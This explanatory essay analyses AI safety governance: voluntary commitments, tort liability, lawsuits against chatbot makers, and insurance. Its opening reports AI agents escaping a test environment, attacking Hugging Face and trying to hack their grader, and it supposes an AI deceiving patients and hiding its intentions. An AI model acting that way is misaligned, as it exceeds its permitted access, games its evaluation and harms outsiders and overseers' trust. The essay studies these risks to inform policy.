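In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. Anthropic's chief executive summarised the incident in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack and that were unrelated to its task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

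He argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies also have a selfish reason to respond, since an incident at one can damage the reputation of the others.

Some companies did respond, though it is hard to know how much the accident influenced them. In September Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on September 29 OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed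 internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Amodei's explanations are also mixed. In September he gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In November he said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

The broadest response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and representatives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

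1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

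The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and these incidents probably influenced the point about hacking.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows for later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

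A joint promise should be easier to keep than one made alone, because each signatory expects its main American rivals to bear similar burdens. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, sets a level of danger at which a company must delay a model. The accord therefore requires little that competition makes hard to do. It also lacks the penalties that made companies comply in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary pledges.

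### Do promises give way, or do companies learn?

After the February revision, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic presents the revision as the result of two and a half years' experience. Its own record of changes contains evidence for both views:

| Revision | Added or tightened | Loosened | Anthropic's reason for loosening |
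|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, up from three | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
| March 2025 | A threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
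| May 2025 | None listed | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few insiders adds little to the main dangers |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and some outside review | No general promise to pause | A careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe |

A company that only gave way to pressure would have little reason to add thresholds, so the additions suggest that Anthropic was learning. But they placed little burden on Anthropic at the time, because a new threshold requires little of a developer until a model approaches it.

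Anthropic made both 2025 changes within about two months of first using its stricter safeguards, in May 2025. That timing looks worse for the company, but a company also learns most about a rule when it has to apply it, so the timing fits both views.

Anthropic kept the main promise that came due. It introduced the promised safeguards even though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and it has maintained them since. Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable. The promises it withdrew in 2026 could have required far more, up to a pause of unknown length while its rivals continued.

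Experience explains some parts of the 2026 revision better than others. Ambiguous test results are a good reason to write better thresholds or to act earlier, but they do not by themselves justify dropping a promise to pause, which depends mainly on the argument about competition. Ambiguity strengthens that argument somewhat, because a company that cannot prove a danger will struggle to persuade rivals to stop too.

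Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later warmed to it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They note that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to stop. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and not the new reports. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk and still justifies a release would attract less attention.

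The evidence so far supports a limited version of the pessimistic view. Anthropic has kept promises at moderate cost and rewritten the one that might have left it far behind its rivals. It still takes some expensive precautions, but it decides when to start and stop them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes does not. Most of this record concerns one company, and OpenAI's clause shows only what the company might do under pressure.

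Researchers could test the two views by dating every change to the 12 companies' frameworks and comparing the dates with rivals' releases and each company's own test results. If companies are learning, they should sometimes tighten a rule at real expense because a test revealed more danger than they expected. If they are giving way, they should loosen rules when a rival catches up, whatever the tests found. Internal records would also help, especially if they show what evidence managers had when they proposed a change and whether they discussed competitors.

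Anthropic's delay could provide such a test in January 2027. If the company has not reached the security and alignment it wanted and a rival has just released a stronger model, extending the delay would be good evidence that it can hold back under pressure, while starting anyway would be evidence against that. If Anthropic starts on time and says it is satisfied, outsiders will learn something only if they can compare the results with a standard the company set beforehand.

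## Does the threat of lawsuits make AI companies more careful?

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework when a rival catches up, but it has much less control over what a court makes it pay after an accident. If companies had to pay for all the harm they cause, many safety measures would be worth the money even under competitive pressure.

The hypothetical developer's safety measure costs $80m ($30m directly and $50m in revenue lost through delay) and cuts the yearly chance of a $10bn accident from 2% to 1%. If courts made the developer pay for the whole $10bn, an accident would cost it $12bn, including $2bn of lost business. The measure would then save an expected $120m (1% of $12bn), which is more than it costs, so the developer would adopt it.

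Now suppose the company has only $5bn to lose. An accident cannot cost its owners more than that, whatever a court awards, so the measure saves them 1% of $5bn, or $50m. That is less than the measure costs, so they decline it. The company would need at least $8bn to lose for the measure to be worth its cost. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. Lawsuits therefore deter a company only to the extent that victims can win and the company can pay.

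### How a damages claim works

Most claims for accidental harm fall under tort law, which in the United States comes mainly from the decisions of state judges. The usual claim is for negligence, and the victim has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the company had to take reasonable care not to injure people like the victim.
2. Breach: it failed to take that care.
3. Causation: the failure led to the injury, in a way the company could have foreseen.
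4. Harm: the victim suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who are not its customers. A successful negligence claim can therefore make a developer pay for harm to outsiders.

Courts consider custom, expert opinion and safety laws when deciding whether there was a breach, and they may compare the price of a precaution with the loss it would have prevented. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips an $80m measure that could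 prevent $100m of expected harm has failed to take reasonable care, even if its rivals skip it too.

Voluntary standards also matter in court. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges generally treat a company's departure from its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that drops a precaution its rivals have kept therefore makes it easier for anyone who later sues it to argue negligence. If all the developers drop the precaution, they can still be found negligent under the tugboat case, but the victim has to persuade a court that a whole industry was careless.

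Foreseeability may be easier to prove in AI cases than in most, because developers keep issuing warnings. Anthropic's prospectus lists rogue agents among its risks. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%, which he called low. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose model wrote a computer worm during a test, and the worm escaped and damaged machines around the world. Two years later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, so a developer could hardly argue in court now that such an escape was unforeseeable.

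Liability is less clear when a criminal uses a model to do the damage. Courts tend to excuse a company if the misuse was unforeseeable, and sometimes even if it was foreseeable. American states have disagreed for years about whether gun manufacturers should be liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they could disagree about AI in the same way.

### How much care each rule encourages

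Courts apply negligence by default, but for some activities they apply strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts reserve strict liability for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they seldom add to the list. Product liability, which covers defective goods, mixes the two in ways that vary from state to state. In a typical case about a defective design, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury, which is close to proving negligence.

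The invented example shows how the rules differ. The table gives the damages the developer would pay in an average year, assuming it has enough money.

| Rule | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts blame the missing measure for any accident | $200m | $0 | $200m |
| Negligence, if victims cannot prove that the missing measure mattered | $0 | $0 | $0 |
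| Strict liability | $200m | $100m | $100m |

A negligence rule can encourage more care than strict liability, or it can encourage no care at all. In the first row, taking the measure frees the developer from all liability, even for accidents that happen anyway. In the second row, the civil standard of proof requires the victim to show that the missing measure would more likely than not have prevented the accident. Since the measure halves the risk, the odds are exactly even, and the victim loses without further evidence about that particular accident. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the AI system caused the harm.

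Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to keep looking for improvements. Even after it has taken the measure, a 1% annual chance of a $10bn accident remains, or $100m of expected harm a year. A developer liable only for negligence can ignore this remaining risk, but a strictly liable one will look for further precautions that courts don't yet know about. If it finds none, it may decide that the model is not worth releasing.

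That last effect is also the main objection to strict liability. A developer collects only part of the benefit its models bring to users and everyone else, so a company that had to pay for all the harm might hold back a model that does more good than harm. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) includes a version of this argument, that courts cannot know enough to weigh the full consequences of strict liability. The objection is strongest for ordinary products with wide benefits. It is weaker when the harm is a catastrophe, since even a very useful model may not be worth a small chance of one.

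### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known argument for using lawsuits against catastrophic AI risk in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has five steps:

1. Training and releasing advanced AI puts outsiders at risk, and developers will take too many risks unless they expect to pay for the harm.
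2. Negligence will not make them pay for enough of it. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer can take every precaution a court would think reasonable and still release something dangerous. Courts also rarely ask whether the company should have built the system at all.
3. Courts should therefore treat the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability.
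4. Even strict liability fails for the worst disasters. No company could pay for them, no insurer would cover them in full, and there might be no working court in which to sue.
5. Smaller accidents can reveal that a developer was running such a risk. When one occurs, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the disaster that might have happened.

One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a drug trial and uses deception to recruit patients. The injured patients can sue, and the company can afford to compensate them. But the incident also suggests that the company released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and that the harm was limited partly because the goal happened to be modest. Ordinary damages would cover the patients' injuries but not the risk that the system could have done more harm with a more ambitious goal.

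Suppose a model has a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for which no court could collect the damages. The expected harm is $50m. The model also has a 2% chance of causing a $500m accident that reveals the same flaw. If the court adds $2.5bn to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment rises by 2% of $2.5bn, or $50m, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. A company with $5bn to lose could pay the $3bn total, and it would have a reason to fix the flaw beforehand.

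If the disaster were ten times as likely, the punitive award would have to be $25bn, and the company would again be unable to pay. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than about nine times the ordinary damages will seldom be constitutional, and this award would be 50 times the ordinary damages. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil wants them to drop. A jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, when even people inside the companies cannot agree on an estimate.

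The argument depends most on its fifth step, which requires that dangerous systems usually cause a smaller, traceable accident before a large one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence that they do, since Amodei read that incident as a sign of a much larger danger. But a system that could hide its intentions well might cause no warning accident, and then the developer would never have to pay punitive damages. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that somebody can pay.

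### Why many victims would lose or never sue

The first obstacle is a lack of evidence. van der Merwe and colleagues describe a thief who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password. She may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company made it. Strict liability would not help her, because she would still have to connect her loss to a particular model.

The threat of lawsuits is also less effective when harm is spread thinly over many people. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, and lawsuits by state attorneys general solve part of this problem. They do little about damage to elections or to the quality of public information, because such damage is seldom an injury for which a court can award money. Many American courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

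Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who must pay when a developer and a user share the blame. If a court assigned half the blame to the user, the hypothetical developer would owe $5bn instead of $10bn. The measure would then save it 1% of $7bn, or $70m, so it would not spend $80m on it. The user may be a small business that cannot pay its half, but some states let the victim collect the whole sum from any one party at fault. In those states, the developer keeps its reason to be careful.

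Courts are also slow, and years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. Most claims that could succeed end in a settlement, which creates no precedent. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats $100m due in eight years as about $47m today. Adding the $20m of business the measure saves brings the total to $67m, again less than $80m. Interest on the award would make up some of the difference. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a long lawsuit is unpleasant enough to influence a company whatever the verdict, but they would still choose regulation over liability if they could have only one.

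The last limit, and the one Weil starts from, is that the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the accidents people fear most. A large enough disaster may leave no solvent defendant, no functioning court or no surviving plaintiff. Judges also sometimes cap a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair.

### Could a large developer pay?

Trout expected the industry's main problem to be that companies were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owed, but he changed his mind while writing *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He asked whether each company could survive an unexpected liability of $20bn. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while many start-ups clearly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between. They were losing money,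 and their value lay mostly in software and staff, which creditors cannot easily sell. But they might have raised the $20bn from investors, unless the accident had scared them away. His figures date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown a great deal since.

Trout chose $20bn because that is about the most insurers would cover for one company, so it is a poor guide to how bad an accident could be. Amodei and OpenAI have written about possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The next table shows the largest share of the harm a company could pay for if a court ordered it to pay for all of it.

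| Harm | Company with $5bn to lose | With $50bn | With $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| $300bn | 2% | 17% | 100% |
| $3 trillion | 0.2% | 2% | 33% |

Even the right-hand column overstates what a company could pay. A company with a stock market value of $1 trillion does not have $1 trillion to spend, and its shares would collapse when news of the accident broke. The biggest developers can therefore pay for any accident that has happened so far and for much worse ones, but probably not for the catastrophes described in their own safety documents.

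Trout also doubts that the amount a company can pay explains much about how it behaves. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash at all times. A start-up that is losing money worries far more about falling behind and losing its investors than about a rare lawsuit. Trout's guess rests on intuition about two people, but it fits the racing models.

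### What the lawsuits have changed so far

Character.AI, which let users chat with invented characters, is the clearest case of a company changing its product after being sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed and treated the app as a product for some of the claims. That October the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. It first limited their chats to two hours a day and introduced age checks, according to Fortune (2025).

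The lawsuits were probably one of several causes of the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the ban followed pressure from lawmakers as well as "a raft of lawsuits", and the ban came a year after Garcia sued. The change was also incomplete. In a later complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that minors could still use other features, including one called Stories.

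Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, and JURIST reports that they did the same with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes its reference to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid a little over $32m for its platform, subject to court approval. Anyone with an unpaid claim now has to share what is left with the other creditors. The families who settled earlier had the advantage of a rich co-defendant in Google, which had paid $2.7bn in a deal with the start-up in 2024.

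OpenAI faces many more claims and has fought them for longer. In February 2026 a California court combined 12 cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The families claim negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability. It has also denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in August 2025. Law360 reported in April that a separate federal case about a murder and suicide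 may also proceed.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, sped up their release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was still working with mental health professionals to strengthen ChatGPT's protections. Whether the changes were enough is in dispute. In one of the newer cases, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT kept talking to him after he told it he was thinking of suicide. He died in April 2026, months after the controls appeared.

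Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. The evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, so a broken voluntary promise can become part of a legal claim. But a company can avoid that kind of claim by promising less as well as by making its product safer. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is closer than any of the chatbot cases to the dangers that worry Weil. It is too early for the state suits to have led to any change in practice.

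These deaths are also unusually easy to bring to court. Each case involves one victim, one product and often a written record of the conversations, and the user had agreed to use the product. A company's response to such cases is weak evidence of how it would treat a risk that is spread across the world and leaves no record.

The largest payment came from a copyright case unrelated to accidents. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and a judge gave preliminary approval that month. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, which changed how it handles data, but the settlement led to no change in its safety practice. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the company could keep building models in much the same way.

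The claim was expensive partly because US copyright law lets a court award at least $750 for each work without proof that the author lost anything. The files themselves were evidence of copying, and because the authors could sue as a class, the minimum award could apply to half a million works. Someone injured by a rogue AI agent has no set minimum award to claim and has to prove each step of the case.

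### Should lawsuits take the place of new rules?

In September 2026 this became a political argument. Dario Amodei had just called for laws to slow AI development, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that the companies were responsible for their own products. Pringle reports that Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face incident and said of the developers, "They can slow down any time they want to." David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9 a new government task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

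Bessent is right that no law stops a developer from slowing down on its own, but liability has to be large to outweigh the revenue the developer would lose by doing so. In the earlier two-company example, both companies rushed when courts made them pay for 20% of the harm and were careful when courts made them pay for 70%. His position therefore depends on existing law being closer to the higher figure, which legal experts doubt.

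Eastland reports the view that existing laws on cybersecurity and product liability may be too weak to deal with rogue agents. For example, the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but a developer whose agent breaks out of a test may not have intended that. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was "unsettled" whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Private victims may have better prospects than federal prosecutors because a negligence claim does not require intent, but they too have few precedents to cite.

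Bessent also accused the developers of asking for a "liability shield" while warning of a 10% chance of extinction. That is a hostile description of what they wanted. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor critical of the industry, gives a more specific list in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026): immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law overriding state laws. None of these directly grants immunity from injured people's claims, but a broadly worded federal override could do so, because tort law is mostly state law. Other proposals would protect developers from some suits if a private auditor certified them.

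One precedent for a partial shield is the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has capped what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself. In the formula, the cap lowers s for the accidents where s is already smallest.

Senators of both parties, by contrast, are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability would partly solve the judgment-proof problem, because a manager can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would address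 the experts' main doubt about rogue agents, though victims would still have to trace the harm and find a company able to pay. Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 to products that go on sale after that date. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, which settles in Europe the question that OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco. Victims do not have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. (The EU abandoned a separate AI Liability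 Directive in 2025.)

These rules remove much of the first obstacle for an injured consumer who knows which AI system was involved, but they do less for the victims of a rogue agent. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Hugging Face, as a business, could not have used it to sue OpenAI for its own losses.

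## Can insurers make AI companies safer?

A company can buy liability insurance against a large damages bill. By some estimates, insurers pay about 90% of the money that accident victims receive through the courts, so the effect of lawsuits on developers depends partly on how insurers behave.

Suppose courts would make the hypothetical developer pay for the whole $10bn accident. Without insurance, it takes the $80m safety measure because the measure saves an expected $100m in damages and $20m in lost business. Now suppose an insurer agrees to pay all the damages for a premium of $200m a year, whatever safety measures the developer takes. The $80m measure then saves the developer only the $20m in lost business, so the developer drops it. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss.

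The insurer can restore the developer's incentive by basing the premium on risk. The measure cuts expected damages from $200m to $100m a year, so the insurer can lower the premium by $100m. The developer then saves $120m again and adopts the measure. Any discount above $60m would be enough.

Insurance can improve on lawsuits when a company is judgment-proof. The developer with only $5bn to lose declined the safety measure because it saved its owners just $50m. If the law made that company insure against the full $10bn, a risk-based premium would give it the same $120m incentive to be careful as a richer company. It would not buy such a policy by choice, because the premium, the safety measure and lost business would together cost its owners about $200m a year, compared with an expected $100m a year from accidents without insurance (2% of $5bn).

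### How an insurer can act like a regulator

Lawyers and economists call the idea regulation by insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the tools that insurers use to reduce claims:

- **Pricing:** riskier customers pay more.
- **Sharing the loss:** the customer pays the first part of any claim. With a flat premium, the hypothetical developer would have to bear the first $6bn before the $80m measure was worth taking.
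- **Conditions:** cyber insurers may require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity.
- **Inspection:** some car insurers track how their customers drive, and nuclear insurers visit power plants.
- **Refusal:** an insurer can turn a customer away, or decline to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms.
- **Research and lobbying:** American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later campaigned for compulsory airbags.

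An insurer's business depends on people fearing accidents, but once it has collected a year's premiums, every accident it prevents adds to its profit. Lower risk also lets it offer lower prices and win customers. Trout cites a study of American drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still.

Pricing is the hardest of these tools to use for AI, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of past accidents that car insurers can learn from. Suppose an insurer covers five developers for ten years. If each developer has a 2% chance of a major accident each year, the chance that none of them has one in that time is 36%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 61%. After ten years without a major accident, the insurer would therefore still know little about whether its customers had halved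 their risk.

Insurers sometimes make up for a lack of data by modelling causes. For example, they use physics to estimate hurricane damage and maps of computer networks to estimate how far a cyberattack could spread. An AI insurer would need a similar model of how an agent escapes from a test and what it does next. Setting conditions on a policy requires less knowledge, because an insurer that is confident a safeguard helps can insist on it without knowing whether it cuts the risk by a tenth or by half.

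### What Trout thinks insurers could correct

Trout's test has two steps. He first looks for distortions, or reasons companies in a market take the wrong amount of care. If there are none, insurers have nothing to improve. He then asks whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. The table gives his view of each distortion in frontier AI.

| Distortion | Does frontier AI show it? | What an insurer could do |
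|---|---|---|
| Companies that cannot pay damages | Many start-ups; not the largest companies, for a $20bn bill | Collect the expected damages in advance |
| A race for market share | Yes, especially for rare catastrophes | Set a minimum standard for every customer |
| Safety research that rivals can copy | Yes | Pay for it on behalf of the industry |
| Buyers who cannot judge safety | Mainly business customers | Vouch for a product by covering its failures |
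| A shared reputation | Yes | Police the careless companies |
| Fear of running out of money | Yes, among start-ups that lose money | Set a minimum standard |
| Hope of a government rescue | Increasingly likely | Take over some emergency relief |
| Overconfidence about rare dangers | Yes, especially in young companies | Employ people to estimate them |
| Managers' short horizons | Probably | Turn a distant loss into a bill due this year |

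Trout considers the race more important than companies' inability to pay, but a fair premium would do little about the race. In the example, risk-based pricing brings the developer's saving back to $120m, the same as without insurance, so a company that would skip a precaution to stay ahead of its rivals would still skip it. An insurer affects the race mainly by imposing conditions and paying for research. It has no stake in which of its customers wins, so it has no reason to let one of them skip precautions.

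The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric are more doubtful that insurance makes companies in financial trouble safer. In their model, a company that mainly fears weak profits takes even less care than one that is simply judgment-proof (unable to pay full damages), while a company that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take too much. They think insurance helps little because it postpones the cost of an accident, and they would rather require companies to hold more assets. Trout replies that this would push weak companies closer to failure, and that premiums make companies pay part of the cost earlier. Even so, he expects insurers only to raise the minimum level of care, which may be well below the best level.

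Much of the table is based on how start-ups behave in general. For AI in particular, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be prioritized more. When the question listed biased AI as an example of safety research, fewer respondents said it should be prioritized "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research, but the researchers may have been less interested in work on bias.

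### When insurers make the effort

Insurers do more for a few large customers than for many small ones, because a careful inspection is worthwhile only if a lot of money is at stake. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get a disproportionate share of attention. Frontier AI fits this condition well because there are only a handful of developers and claims could be enormous.

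Insurers can improve safety more easily if claims arrive soon after the mistake. Insurers of asbestos companies faced huge claims decades after workers breathed in the fibres, when a higher premium could no longer protect anyone. An AI agent's break-in to a company's systems may be discovered within weeks, but harms that take longer to appear would cause the same problem as asbestos.

Other conditions fit frontier AI badly. Insurers need settled law, but few precedents exist for accidents caused by AI agents. They do better with risks that change slowly, and developers release new models every few months. They also struggle with criminals, who adapt to each new defence, and much of the danger from AI comes from misuse.

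Trout wants strict liability for catastrophes because it gives companies less scope to avoid liability through legal argument. Suppose good lawyers could cut the hypothetical developer's chance of losing in court from 100% to 50%. Expected damages would fall from $200m to $100m a year, saving the insurer as much as the safety measure would, without making anyone safer. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, because courts judge each company partly by what the others do.

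Evidence from pollution insurance supports Trout's focus on catastrophes. The studies he cites suggest that insurance sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution or reduced it only slightly. But it appears to have reduced the harm from rare, serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

### Nuclear power, the favourable case

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power plants until they could get affordable insurance, and no insurer would take the risk alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, made clear who was liable and committed the government to covering losses above the insured amount. Insurers then formed a pool that became American Nuclear Insurers. According to Trout, the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium for weaknesses it finds. The surcharges broadly match the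 federal regulator's assessments.

The insurers also priced the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A well-known government-commissioned study had estimated once every 20,000 years. In 1992 a review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers had very few claims to learn from, and AI insurers would have to price risk under the same constraint.

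But American Nuclear Insurers already covered plant operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without that insurance. The accident persuaded operators that each depended on the others' reputation, and they founded two organisations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects and grades plants, partly with engineers on loan from other operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's cover, and their inspection results affect their premiums.

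The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but it can also turn to the government. It once passed damaging information about a plant owner to the federal regulator, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The threat of going to the regulator works because the regulator can revoke a licence. AI companies don't need a comparable licence to train a model in the United States.

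The government also backed the insurers financially, but later replaced its promise to pay with a rule that all operators must contribute if an accident's costs exceed the first layer of insurance. American Nuclear Insurers has been profitable, though the most it will pay has barely risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

Nuclear power was easier to insure in two other ways. A reactor changes little over decades, so what an inspector learns stays useful. Most American utilities at the time were also regional monopolies, so one that shut a plant for repairs rarely lost customers to another, whereas a frontier developer that delays a release can lose customers within weeks. The mutual covers operators' own losses, such as damage to a plant, which they already had good reason to avoid, so it is weaker evidence about harm to outsiders.

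### Cyber insurance, the unfavourable case

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, expect AI insurers to repeat its failures. According to Trout's account of their 2025 paper, cyber insurers struggle to judge a particular company's security. They base premiums on easily checked facts such as size and industry, and they limit or exclude coverage for the largest losses. After a breach, lawyers hired by insurers may keep damaging findings confidential, which protects the customer in court but makes it harder to learn from the failure.

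In the example, a premium that depends only on revenue has the same effect as a flat premium. The developer would get no discount for taking the safety measure, so it would decline and save $20m.

Trout accepts that pricing each company's technology will be difficult, but he gives three replies:

1. Insurers can use conditions where they cannot use prices. They could refuse to cover an AI product without defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads.
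2. A crude premium still discourages risky growth. If it rises with the number of users, a developer has some reason to release a dangerous product less widely.
3. A government agency would find AI just as hard to assess, since most of the experts work for the developers.

Trout also defends cyber insurers' record. The NotPetya attack cost them about $3bn in 2017, yet American cyber insurers' losses that year were only 32.4% of their premiums. He attributes a jump in claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when the sudden move to remote work left companies exposed. Premiums rose sharply and then fell.

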